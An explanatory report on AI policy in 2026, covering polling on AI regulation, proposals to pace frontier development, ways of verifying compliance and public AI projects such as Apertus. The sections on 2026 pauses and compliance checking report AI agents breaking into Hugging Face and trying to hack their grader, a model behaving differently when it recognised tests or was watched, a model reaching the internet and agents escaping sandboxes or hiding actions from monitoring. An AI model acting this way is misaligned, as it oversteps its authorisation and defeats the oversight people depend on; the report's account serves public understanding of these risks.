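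Voters mostly keep supporting AI rules when someone mentions China, contrary to the usual assumption in political debate. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Fewer Republicans than Democrats took this view, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. A majority in the firm's 2025 survey had also wanted to keep America's lead and to slow China's development of AI.

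Mentioning China may still slightly increase support for speed. About 20 per cent of voters chose speed in the Fox poll, which mentioned China, compared with 9 per cent of adults in Gallup's, which did not. But Gallup recorded 11 per cent as unsure, while the Fox figures leave almost no room for undecided voters, so some of the difference may come from people whom Fox pressed to choose. The polls were also taken months apart and sampled different groups.

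A better comparison uses answers from the same respondents. In an online poll in June 2026, AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of approaches (AIPI, *AI Toplines*, 2026).

| Choice offered to the same voters | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation of AI systems, or guardrails against extreme risks | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation, or a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | 17% | 63% | 19% |
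| The same ban, or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Help American companies develop AI quickly, or review advanced models for serious risks | 19% | 69% | 12% |
| Keep powerful AI from America's enemies and maintain its strategic advantage, or give developers freedom to innovate | 71% | 17% | 12% |

A ban won 63 per cent support when the alternative was no regulation, but 21 per cent when the alternative was guardrails. These results are consistent because most voters like guardrails best, then a ban, then no regulation, and each question offered only two of the three. At least two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over guardrails. A group that wants a ban could accurately cite the 63 per cent, while a company that opposes one could accurately cite the 66 per cent who preferred guardrails.

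Answers about the national contest also depend on the alternatives offered. Strategic advantage got 71 per cent against freedom for developers, and a safety review got 69 per cent against speed, although the introduction to that question mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors. Voters seem to want both the lead and the review, and each wins when the pollster sets it against something less popular. AIPI wrote these questions to suit its own interests and put the argument for safety last in several of them, but support for a safety review hardly moved when AIPI changed the description or added opposing arguments. Across five wordings, between 59 and 69 per cent supported some form of government testing or review.

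Pollsters have said much less about the benefits people might give up by slowing AI development. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, curing diseases was the most popular reason to develop expert-level AI, and 83 per cent called it a good one. None of the questions about slowing mentions that a delay might hold up cures. Including this would probably reduce support for slowing, but nobody has measured by how much. A question that also gave the size of the risk would be fairer still, since the net effect of a year's delay depends on both the benefits and the risk.

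The label on a survey result can mislead readers. In its first report, the Annenberg center found that 43 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on "relations between the United States and China". The next report lists the same figures under "U.S. competition with China". Its readers might think that 43 per cent expect AI to weaken America against China, when respondents may have meant only that the two countries will get on worse.

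### Why majorities may not get their way

Most people who want slower AI development do not vote on the issue. More than 60 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats told Ipsos in 2026 that the government should regulate AI and that AI development should slow, according to The Verge. But when Ipsos asked what was on people's minds, AI and data centres were not at the top of the list. Politicians therefore risk little by ignoring this opinion. Investors and executives care much more about the issue, and some of them fund political groups that oppose strict AI rules.

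Those who do care don't know whom to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans. In the ABC poll two weeks later, 49 per cent trusted neither. Some of that gap may come from the answer options, because nearly two in ten AP-NORC respondents said they trusted both parties equally, an answer that does not appear in ABC's results. Either way, neither party had won much trust on AI a month before an election. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, sees an opportunity, since supporters of both parties are concerned about AI and whichever party convinces them first could gain.

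Voters also disagree about who should act. In Fox's poll, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent the states, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Annenberg offered only two choices, and 52 per cent picked the federal government and 15 per cent the states, with a third unsure. The argument in Congress over pre-emption is largely about this question, and the public has no clear answer to it.

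The sense of having no influence is harder to measure, because pollsters ask about trust and representation instead. In April 2025 Quinnipiac University (2025) asked whether the people leading AI development represented respondents' interests. Five per cent thought they did, 37 per cent thought they did not, and 54 per cent said they didn't know enough to say. According to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds of 2,064 adults polled in May 2026 thought that government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure appropriate use. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reported a December 2025 poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, in which 81 per cent of Democrats and 74 per cent of Republicans thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.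 These polls show that many people doubt the institutions, but not whether they think the technology itself is beyond control.

Their doubts have some basis. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 per cent of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. That same month, the House passed its ban on state AI laws. The essay attributes the continuing pressure on state laws to industry lobbyists. Lobbyists can lose, as they did when the Senate defeated the ban, but Trump's executive order followed within six months.

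Data centres are an exception. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent, and strong opposition from 31 to 44 per cent. Most respondents took both surveys, so a change in the sample is unlikely to explain the rise. Their view of AI's overall effect on the country hardly changed in those four months. In ABC's October poll, 72 per cent opposed a new data centre in their own community.

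A data centre needs land, electricity and usually a local permit, and residents can object at the permit meeting. The Verge notes that communities have stalled projects across the United States. The polls don't show whether these successes or higher electricity bills made people more willing to object. In the ABC poll, 66 per cent opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, so the opposition is not only about wanting them built somewhere else.

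## Slowing AI development

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, but slowing it could mean delaying one product for a month or stopping a whole line of research for decades. A proposal to slow AI is clear only if it specifies what would slow down, who would decide and when the slowdown would end.

| Kind of slowing | What slows | Who can order it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Public access to a finished model | The developer, or a regulator that can block releases | When the model passes its tests, or when waiting costs too much |
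| Paused training run | The making of one model | The developer or a regulator | On a set date, or once safeguards are ready |
| Cap on computing power | The size of training runs, or the share of chips used for research | One or more governments | When legislators raise the cap |
| Data-centre moratorium | New buildings or their connections to the grid | A city, state or country | Usually on a set date or when new rules are ready |
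| International halt | All development above an agreed level | Governments, by treaty | When agreed conditions are met |

None of these would take away a chatbot people already use. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, businesses and scientists could keep finding uses for the existing ones.

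The measures also deal with different dangers. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk said in September 2026 that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release prevents outsiders from misusing a model. It does little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors, because the developer can still use the model internally.

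Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts the options for slowing AI development into three types. Input limits reduce the resources that go into development, safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they continue, and speed limits cap the rate of progress. Leicht finds input limits easy to measure and agree on but also easy to game, and recommends combining all three types.

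### From a pause to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No leading lab stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

Amodei still thinks that pausing in 2023 made little sense. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, so slowing down would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for safety research. It is a weaker objection to pausing to write laws, which the letter also called for, and Amodei himself now says that society needs time for public deliberation.

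The institute's next statement, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The statement was narrower than the previous one because it left existing kinds of AI alone, but more drastic because it replaced a six-month limit with conditions that might never be met. It did not say who would enforce the ban or decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

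On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories, who included Amodei, wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and the signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone. This is the weaker kind of inevitability claim, that AI will keep advancing at full speed unless many people act together.

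In his September essay, Amodei went further and said that the industry had to slow down now, for two reasons. Recursive self-improvement had begun to speed up progress across the industry, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet.

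He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He also proposed that governments seek a wider agreement that includes China. He said that pacing did not mean halting training. Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

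On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for a federal law. One is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including those that companies use only internally. The same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how much more capable than people a superintelligence may become, and requiring companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each of a series of thresholds.

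Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's measures would gain too little time. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives estimates from the group's computer model. If the 60-to-90-day waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which would delay these by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up. These estimates are very uncertain and depend on the model's assumptions about how quickly AI will automate its own development.

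Even if they are only roughly right, Amodei's waiting period would gain less time than he wants. He wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The waiting period would gain a few months, though a government willing to block models could add to that. Lifland believes researchers need many years. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

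Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. This separates feasibility from desirability, because a pause that included China would address his concern about authoritarian states but not his other two reasons.

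### The pauses of 2026

Companies have slowed some of their own work this year.

| Who and when | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Security worries and a new model's skill at hacking | Training of its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the former; the large run resumed on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Security and alignment problems | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks |
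| OpenAI, September | A research model got onto the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra strayed beyond its authorised tasks in tests | A public release planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Initial training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI ended its August pause without settling whether its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, was safe. The company had found the model to be extremely good at hacking. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that Astra recognised about half of their tests as tests, so its good behaviour proved little. Astra also wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September.

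The September pause achieved more. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, which they did by finding previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Eleven days were enough for useful security work, but this is little evidence of whether a longer pause would solve the harder problem of controlling a system more capable than its makers.

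GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI had already built the model when it shelved the release. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. Shelving it kept it from customers, but that alone would not have stopped OpenAI from using the same methods in its next model.

Anthropic's delay covers pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said the company wanted higher standards before training its next generation. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving models to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News. Smaller research projects continue and will recover some of the lost time. Lifland's model estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous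 capabilities by only two or three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress on security in January.

These pauses disprove only the crudest form of the claim that nobody can stop AI. A company can halt a valuable training run and restart it later, as OpenAI did twice in two months. But each company decided for itself when to stop and resume, the pauses lasted weeks at most, and rivals kept working. Nobody has shown that a whole industry can stop for a year, and these pauses don't show that it can't, because no government ordered any of them.

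### Moratoria on data centres

Local governments have halted data centres for longer than any AI company has paused training, mostly for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much electricity, and resumed in 2022 with stricter efficiency conditions. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a large project near their drinking-water wells. Texas has paused approvals for connecting data centres to its grid.

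A moratorium of this kind is easy to enforce because officials can see whether anyone is building. But it has little effect on AI as a whole if developers can build elsewhere. While Singapore refused permits, many developers went across the border to Johor, Malaysia. A pause on grid connections doesn't stop a company that builds its own power station, and computers already running are unaffected.

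A national moratorium on data center construction would be harder for companies to avoid, though they could still build abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI. It would restrict the growth of computing power in the United States, including computers meant for hospitals or ordinary office software. A cap on the largest training runs would target frontier models more precisely but would be much harder to enforce.

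### Rivals who carry on

The most common objection to slowing down is that others will not. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards.

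A law binding all American AI companies would largely answer the objection that one of them can't slow down while the others continue. Some people in the industry would apparently welcome such a law. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, said that some of them "want to be stopped by an external force" but feel unable to stop on their own. They are right about the position of a single company, but Congress could require every American company to slow down.

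An American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, so how long it could safely delay AI development depends partly on the size of the American lead, which is disputed. Leicht thinks the lead is large enough for Congress or the president to restrict AI without a deal with China. But if it is only two or three months, as Asia Society estimated, a delay of 60 to 90 days for each new model could use up most of it. Amodei's answer is to slow down while lengthening the lead through tighter controls on advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft.

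That combination makes agreement with China harder. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The reaction is unsurprising, since Amodei's essay asked Beijing to cooperate while recommending that America cut off its chips. Offering a pause first, as Lifland suggests, might be more persuasive, because America would be giving something up. If China refused a deal and kept racing, his plan would limit the risk by having America resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

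According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei describes four levels of international cooperation, some of which he expects to be easier to agree on than others. Governments might begin by banning dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and then require safety assessments before release. Limits on AI self-improvement and on the general pace of development would come later. A country could gain a large advantage by secretly breaking a limit on self-improvement, so governments would need much better evidence that others were complying.

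### Checking that others comply

Governments could look for large training runs in at least three ways. The first is to track advanced chips. Few factories make them, so governments could require a serial number for each chip and a record of who owns it. Inspectors could then count the chips in data centres. Missing chips could be a sign of a hidden training run, though smuggled chips and those sold before the register began would leave gaps in the records.

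Electricity use is a second source of evidence. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If developers achieve 40 per cent of that in practice, 30,000 chips need a little over three months for a run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. With cooling and other equipment, they draw about 42 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes. Power companies and satellites can detect a site like that. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would draw little more than a large office building, but it would need nearly eight years for the same run. Newer chips are faster, so every few years inspectors must be able to find smaller clusters.

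Inspectors would still need to know what the chips are doing, and Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and the developer would hand over a record of the training run. Inspectors would then repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the run and check that they got the same result. They could catch a false record without repeating the whole run, but they would also need to confirm that the record covered every chip.

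Chips and power are much less useful for checking a rule about how a company uses a finished model, such as Amodei's waiting period, because a laboratory that secretly let a new model design its successor might need few extra computers. Someone would have to see the work from inside, which is the purpose of embedded evaluators. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, tried something similar in a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, The Straits Times reported. Outside reviewers can therefore find problems that a company has missed, but a single review doesn't show that the company fixed them.

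Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. He notes that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas evaluators invited by a company cannot punish it. Amodei's November proposal partly meets this objection because it would legally require evaluators and let the government block models.

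Choosing what to check is also difficult. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research, while Amodei thinks developers could evade such caps more easily than tests of how a model behaves. But a test is weak evidence about a model that can recognise it, as Astra often could. An agreement that used both would be harder to cheat than one that used either alone, but would cost more to run.

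### A sudden jump afterwards

Some people fear that a pause would make AI more dangerous later. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles each year, so successive runs have sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8. If governments halt training for three years while companies keep buying chips, the first run afterwards could go straight from 1 to 8. The size-8 model would arrive in the same year as without a halt, and researchers would have missed the chance to find faults in the models of sizes 2 and 4. The pause would have gained time only for work that did not need new models. Leicht calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position.

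Whether this happens depends on what else stops and how training resumes. If the halt also covers new data centres, there is less unused computing power when it ends. Governments could also require developers to resume in steps. If they allowed a run of size 2 at the end of the third year and one doubling every six months after that, the size-8 model would arrive a year late, and researchers would have studied the size-2 and size-4 models first. This limit would be hard to maintain, because every company would have the chips to go faster and a strong reason to ask for an exception.

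The jump is also small when a pause is short. If computing power doubles yearly, a six-week delay would make the next run about 8 per cent larger. The objection matters far more for an international halt of many years than for anything that companies did in 2026. Training methods can also improve during a halt, and a cap on chips would not prevent that. A halt of years would have to restrict some research too, which would be harder to police and would delay a larger amount of useful work.

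### A slowdown that suits its designers

Anthropic and OpenAI lead the industry, and a slowdown could protect their position, much as licensing would. Karpf points out that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's flotation. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, the largest flotation in history according to UA.News. It announced the six-week training delay eleven days later. A company with that much money can withstand such a delay more easily than a start-up can.

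OpenAI's proposal has a related weakness, because the company suggests the measure as well as the limit. It wants to base shared thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain about the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing between four equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but the result depends on the text that testers choose, and later training can make a model much better at tasks without improving its text prediction. OpenAI says regulators should use perplexity alongside other tests. It has also published its own perplexity figures over time, although rivals could learn from them.

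The evidence that the companies only want protection is mixed. A company with only that aim would probably ask for weak national rules that override stricter state ones. In his November essay, Amodei instead asked for federal rules that let states go further in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line Mowshowitz quotes. Legislators can act on that statement without trusting his motives by having people outside the industry choose the thresholds, decide when a company may resume and impose the penalties.

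## Public AI and other paths of development

Slowing AI would delay it, but the same few companies could still decide what to build. Other proposals would change what people build, for whom and under whose control, whatever the pace. The most detailed of these is public AI, which means AI models, computing power or services that everyone can use, that are publicly accountable and that remain available as public goods.

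The Public AI Network (2024), whose members work at organisations such as Chatham House and the Aspen Institute, set out three criteria for public AI in a white paper. Everyone must be able to use it free or at cost, the public must have ultimate control over it, and funding and rules must keep it going and stop a private owner from closing it off. A city library that offers readers a commercial chatbot under a two-year contract provides access but not control or permanence, because the librarians can't change how the chatbot works and readers lose it if the company raises the price beyond what the city can pay.

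The network includes permanence because users spent billions of hours building up social media sites such as Twitter and Reddit, which looked like public spaces until their owners needed profits and began to restrict them.

Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, use similar criteria but treat publicness as a matter of degree. They divide AI into three main layers: the computing power that trains and runs models, the data that models learn from, and the models themselves. The network also counts the applications that people build on models, and services such as auditing. Sieker and colleagues sort projects into six levels:

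| Level | Example | What makes it public | What limits this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A company shares a component | PyTorch, Meta's software for building AI | Anyone can use and change it | Meta still has the leading role |
| 2. A company runs a platform with public uses | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data | Anyone can share and download | A company controls it |
| 3. Public computers | The European Union's AI factories | Public money and some public control | Users need not share their results unless the rules say so |
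| 4. A public component | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech | Open data made for public benefit | It covers only one layer |
| 5. A public system on commercial computers | Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI | Open model, code and training data | The institute trained it on Google's computers |
| 6. A system public at every layer | Alia, a model for Spain's languages | Public data, model and supercomputer | The chips come from Nvidia |

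Sieker and colleagues describe the highest level as free from commercial dependencies, but Alia depends on commercial chips. They admit that few projects, if any, fully meet their definition.

A model that anyone can download is of little use to most people. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory, so somebody has to run it as a service. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that model weights alone are "inert" for all but a small elite with money, computers and engineers. In 2024 the Public AI Network could not name any public utility that offered a complete AI service.

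### Open, state-owned and sovereign AI

People often confuse public AI with open-weight models, state-owned AI and sovereign AI. Releasing a model's weights lets people use that model but gives them no say in the next one. Sieker and colleagues consider Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral's models only weakly public, partly because their developers reveal little about the training data. Olmo is harder to classify because its non-profit developer publishes everything, but the public still has no say in what this private institute builds next.

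Falcon is a borderline case of state-owned AI. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute developed it and lets anyone download it. The Public AI Network lists Falcon among its public models, but people in the United Arab Emirates can't vote out the government that controls it, so it seems to fail the network's test of accountability.

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build or run under its own laws without depending on foreign companies. It need not be public, since it could be a secret system for the army. Switzerland's Apertus is both sovereign and, by most tests, public. The Swiss AI Initiative's page *Open weights, open data, open science* calls it a "Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI", and its openness has allowed people in other countries to adapt it. Apertus does less well on accountability, because the project began with researchers and available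 chips rather than public demand. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) reports that the launch of a new public supercomputer with about 11,000 advanced chips prompted the decision to build it. Its developers also wanted to show that people could train a large model responsibly.

### What Apertus cost and who uses it

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released the AI model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The body that oversees the universities gave the wider Swiss AI Initiative more than 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028, as well as time on the centre's supercomputer.

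Lu and colleagues, some of whom helped to build Apertus, report that training the larger version took about 6 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), or about two months of continuous work on 4,096 Nvidia chips. They list costs for models from DeepSeek and the Allen Institute that both work out to $2 per chip-hour. At that price, the Apertus run would have cost about $12 million. They also cite Epoch AI's estimate that all the computing behind a model, including experiments, comes to 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. The total might be $14 million to $48 million, or somewhat more, since Apertus used newer chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend $48 million on capital projects about every 35 minutes in 2026.

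People downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, according to *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr*, an article from Swissinfo, part of the Swiss public broadcaster. Downloads are a poor measure of use, and Oleg Lavrovsky, head of the Apertus community, knew of only about 70 outside deployments and just over a hundred adapted versions. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents. This especially helps its migration office, whose documents are sensitive and come in many languages. In Basel, the news site Bajour runs Apertus on its own computers to draft a newsletter and search cantonal parliament debates for inconsistent statements by politicians, according to DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

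Apertus is good at languages. About 40 per cent of its training data is not in English, compared with an estimated 10 per cent for other current models. Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds products with Apertus, often prefers it for translating between Switzerland's four national languages. On programming, mathematics and logic, though, the 70-billion version clearly trails open-weight models of similar size. An Artificialy manager estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The company has a commercial interest in Apertus, so its criticism is more persuasive than its praise.

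The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. It found that version 1.5, released in July 2026, gave more useful answers and was better at declining to answer when it lacked information. But commercial models still stayed closer to their sources, and Liip had not used Apertus for any client. Some mistakes came from the software around the model. For example, the tool gave an inaccurate figure for Zurich's population partly because it had picked an outdated source.

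### Other public projects

Governments have funded the other well-known projects very unevenly.

| Project | Money | Computing power and models | Who benefits | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | Over 20 million francs for the wider initiative, plus computer time | 4,096 chips for the largest run; 8 and 70 billion parameters | At least 70 known deployments | Running, with version 2.0 planned for 2027 |
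| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), United States | A task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years | Computers and credits from agencies and companies; no flagship model | Hundreds of research projects | A pilot since 2024, far below the size the task force proposed |
| CalCompute, California | None guaranteed by the law that created it | None yet specified | Intended for researchers and the public | A plan due by 1 January 2027 |
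| Current AI, international | $400 million pledged at its launch in 2025, with a goal of $2.5 billion | Funds open data and tools | Developers of AI in the public interest | Funded by pledges |
| AI factories, European Union | About €10 billion for supercomputers and factories, 2021–27 | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 | Researchers and young companies | Funded and partly running |

NAIRR shows how large the gap between approval and funding can be. In 2023 the task force proposed a national service that would give researchers computers, data and training. The National Science Foundation started a two-year pilot in January 2024, largely with contributions from other agencies and companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. The Trump administration supported NAIRR in its Action Plan, so even the leading official text on winning the race includes a public project. The proposed $2.6 billion is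 about $430 million a year, or 0.06 per cent of what the four technology companies planned to spend in 2026. In 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run the service.

California's legislators first proposed CalCompute, a public cloud for AI research, in the vetoed SB 1047 and revived it in SB 53. But that part of SB 53 takes effect only if they set aside money for it, and it requires only a plan for the cloud.

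France, several other governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Google was among the first supporters. Its support may be sincere, but helping to pay for an alternative to its own products also gives it influence over what that alternative becomes.

The EU's AI factories have by far the most computing power on this list. The supercomputer at one of them, in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 advanced chips. But the factories mostly lend this power to others, and Sieker and colleagues find it unclear how open the factories are unless access comes with conditions. Without conditions, taxpayers could pay to train a model that a start-up then keeps secret. Sieker and colleagues recommend "conditional computing", which requires developers who use public computers to publish the model or serve some other public purpose.

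### Tools that support workers

The Public AI Network suggests that public developers could favour technologies that expand what people can do over those that replace them. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson made a fuller case for this in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023). For instance, an electrician might use an AI tool to diagnose an unfamiliar fault and take on work that used to need a specialist. The three economists think companies won't build enough of these tools on their own. They want governments to fund research on them, to gain enough expertise to judge which ones schools and hospitals should buy, and to stop taxing labour more heavily than machines.

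The tax proposal would change some decisions to automate but not others. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $55,000. If labour is taxed at 25 per cent and equipment at 5 per cent, the worker costs the firm $62,500 and the machine $57,750, so the firm buys the machine even though the worker was cheaper before tax. That is roughly the gap in tax rates that Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated for the United States after 2017. If both were taxed at 15 per cent, the firm would keep the worker. But if the machine cost only $20,000, no plausible change in these taxes would save the job.

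Some evidence suggests that AI tools designed to assist workers can raise productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents at one company, some of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies. Those with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average, and new or less skilled agents resolved 34 per cent more. In 2024 the payments company Klarna chose to replace workers doing similar work, announcing that its chatbot did the job of 700 agents. A year later it was hiring people again because quality had suffered. Companies could choose either design, though an employer could also respond to a 14 per cent gain by employing fewer agents.

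### Systems that answer but do not act

Another path is to build AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. In February 2025 a group led by Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposed such an AI, called "Scientist AI". One part of the system would generate theories to explain its data. Another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer was. That June, Bengio started a non-profit, LawZero, with about $30 million from donors to develop the idea.

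Bengio's group also wants to use such a system as a guard on AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guard would estimate the probability of harm under each theory that fits the data, then average the estimates, weighting each by how likely the theory is. Suppose that one theory, which is 99 per cent likely, gives an action a 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, and another, which is 1 per cent likely, gives it a 50 per cent chance. The weighted average is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 50, or about 0.6 per cent. If the limit is 0.5 per cent, the guard blocks the action, even though the risk under the likelier theory alone is below the limit.

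The proposal answers one version of the argument that delay leads to deaths, because researchers could keep using AI for medicine without building systems that act on their own. Narrow systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold already help in this way. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and its makers have published more than 200 million predictions for anyone to use. A program that only predicts protein shapes could not break into a company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

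Competition is a serious obstacle to Scientist AI. Gwern argued in 2016 that AI systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise, because waiting for a human to approve each step slows a system down. A non-agentic system is also easy to turn into an agent, since a simple program could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and then carry out the answer. Scientist AI would therefore need rules about how people use it. Nobody has yet shown that it works at the scale of the best current models.

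### Refusal and community-led design

Some critics object that public AI assumes people need the technology. The Public AI Network starts from the premise that some AI capabilities are so important that everyone should have them, which settles the question of whether to build them. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models ended her job at Google. She wanted research to begin with communities' needs, and DAIR also defends their right to do without a technology.

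We and AI, a British non-profit that works on public understanding of AI, groups such responses under "Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining". These can be quite different acts. For example, if a hospital buys software that records consultations, nurses might campaign against it, decline to use it, demand control of the recordings, or design an alternative with their patients.

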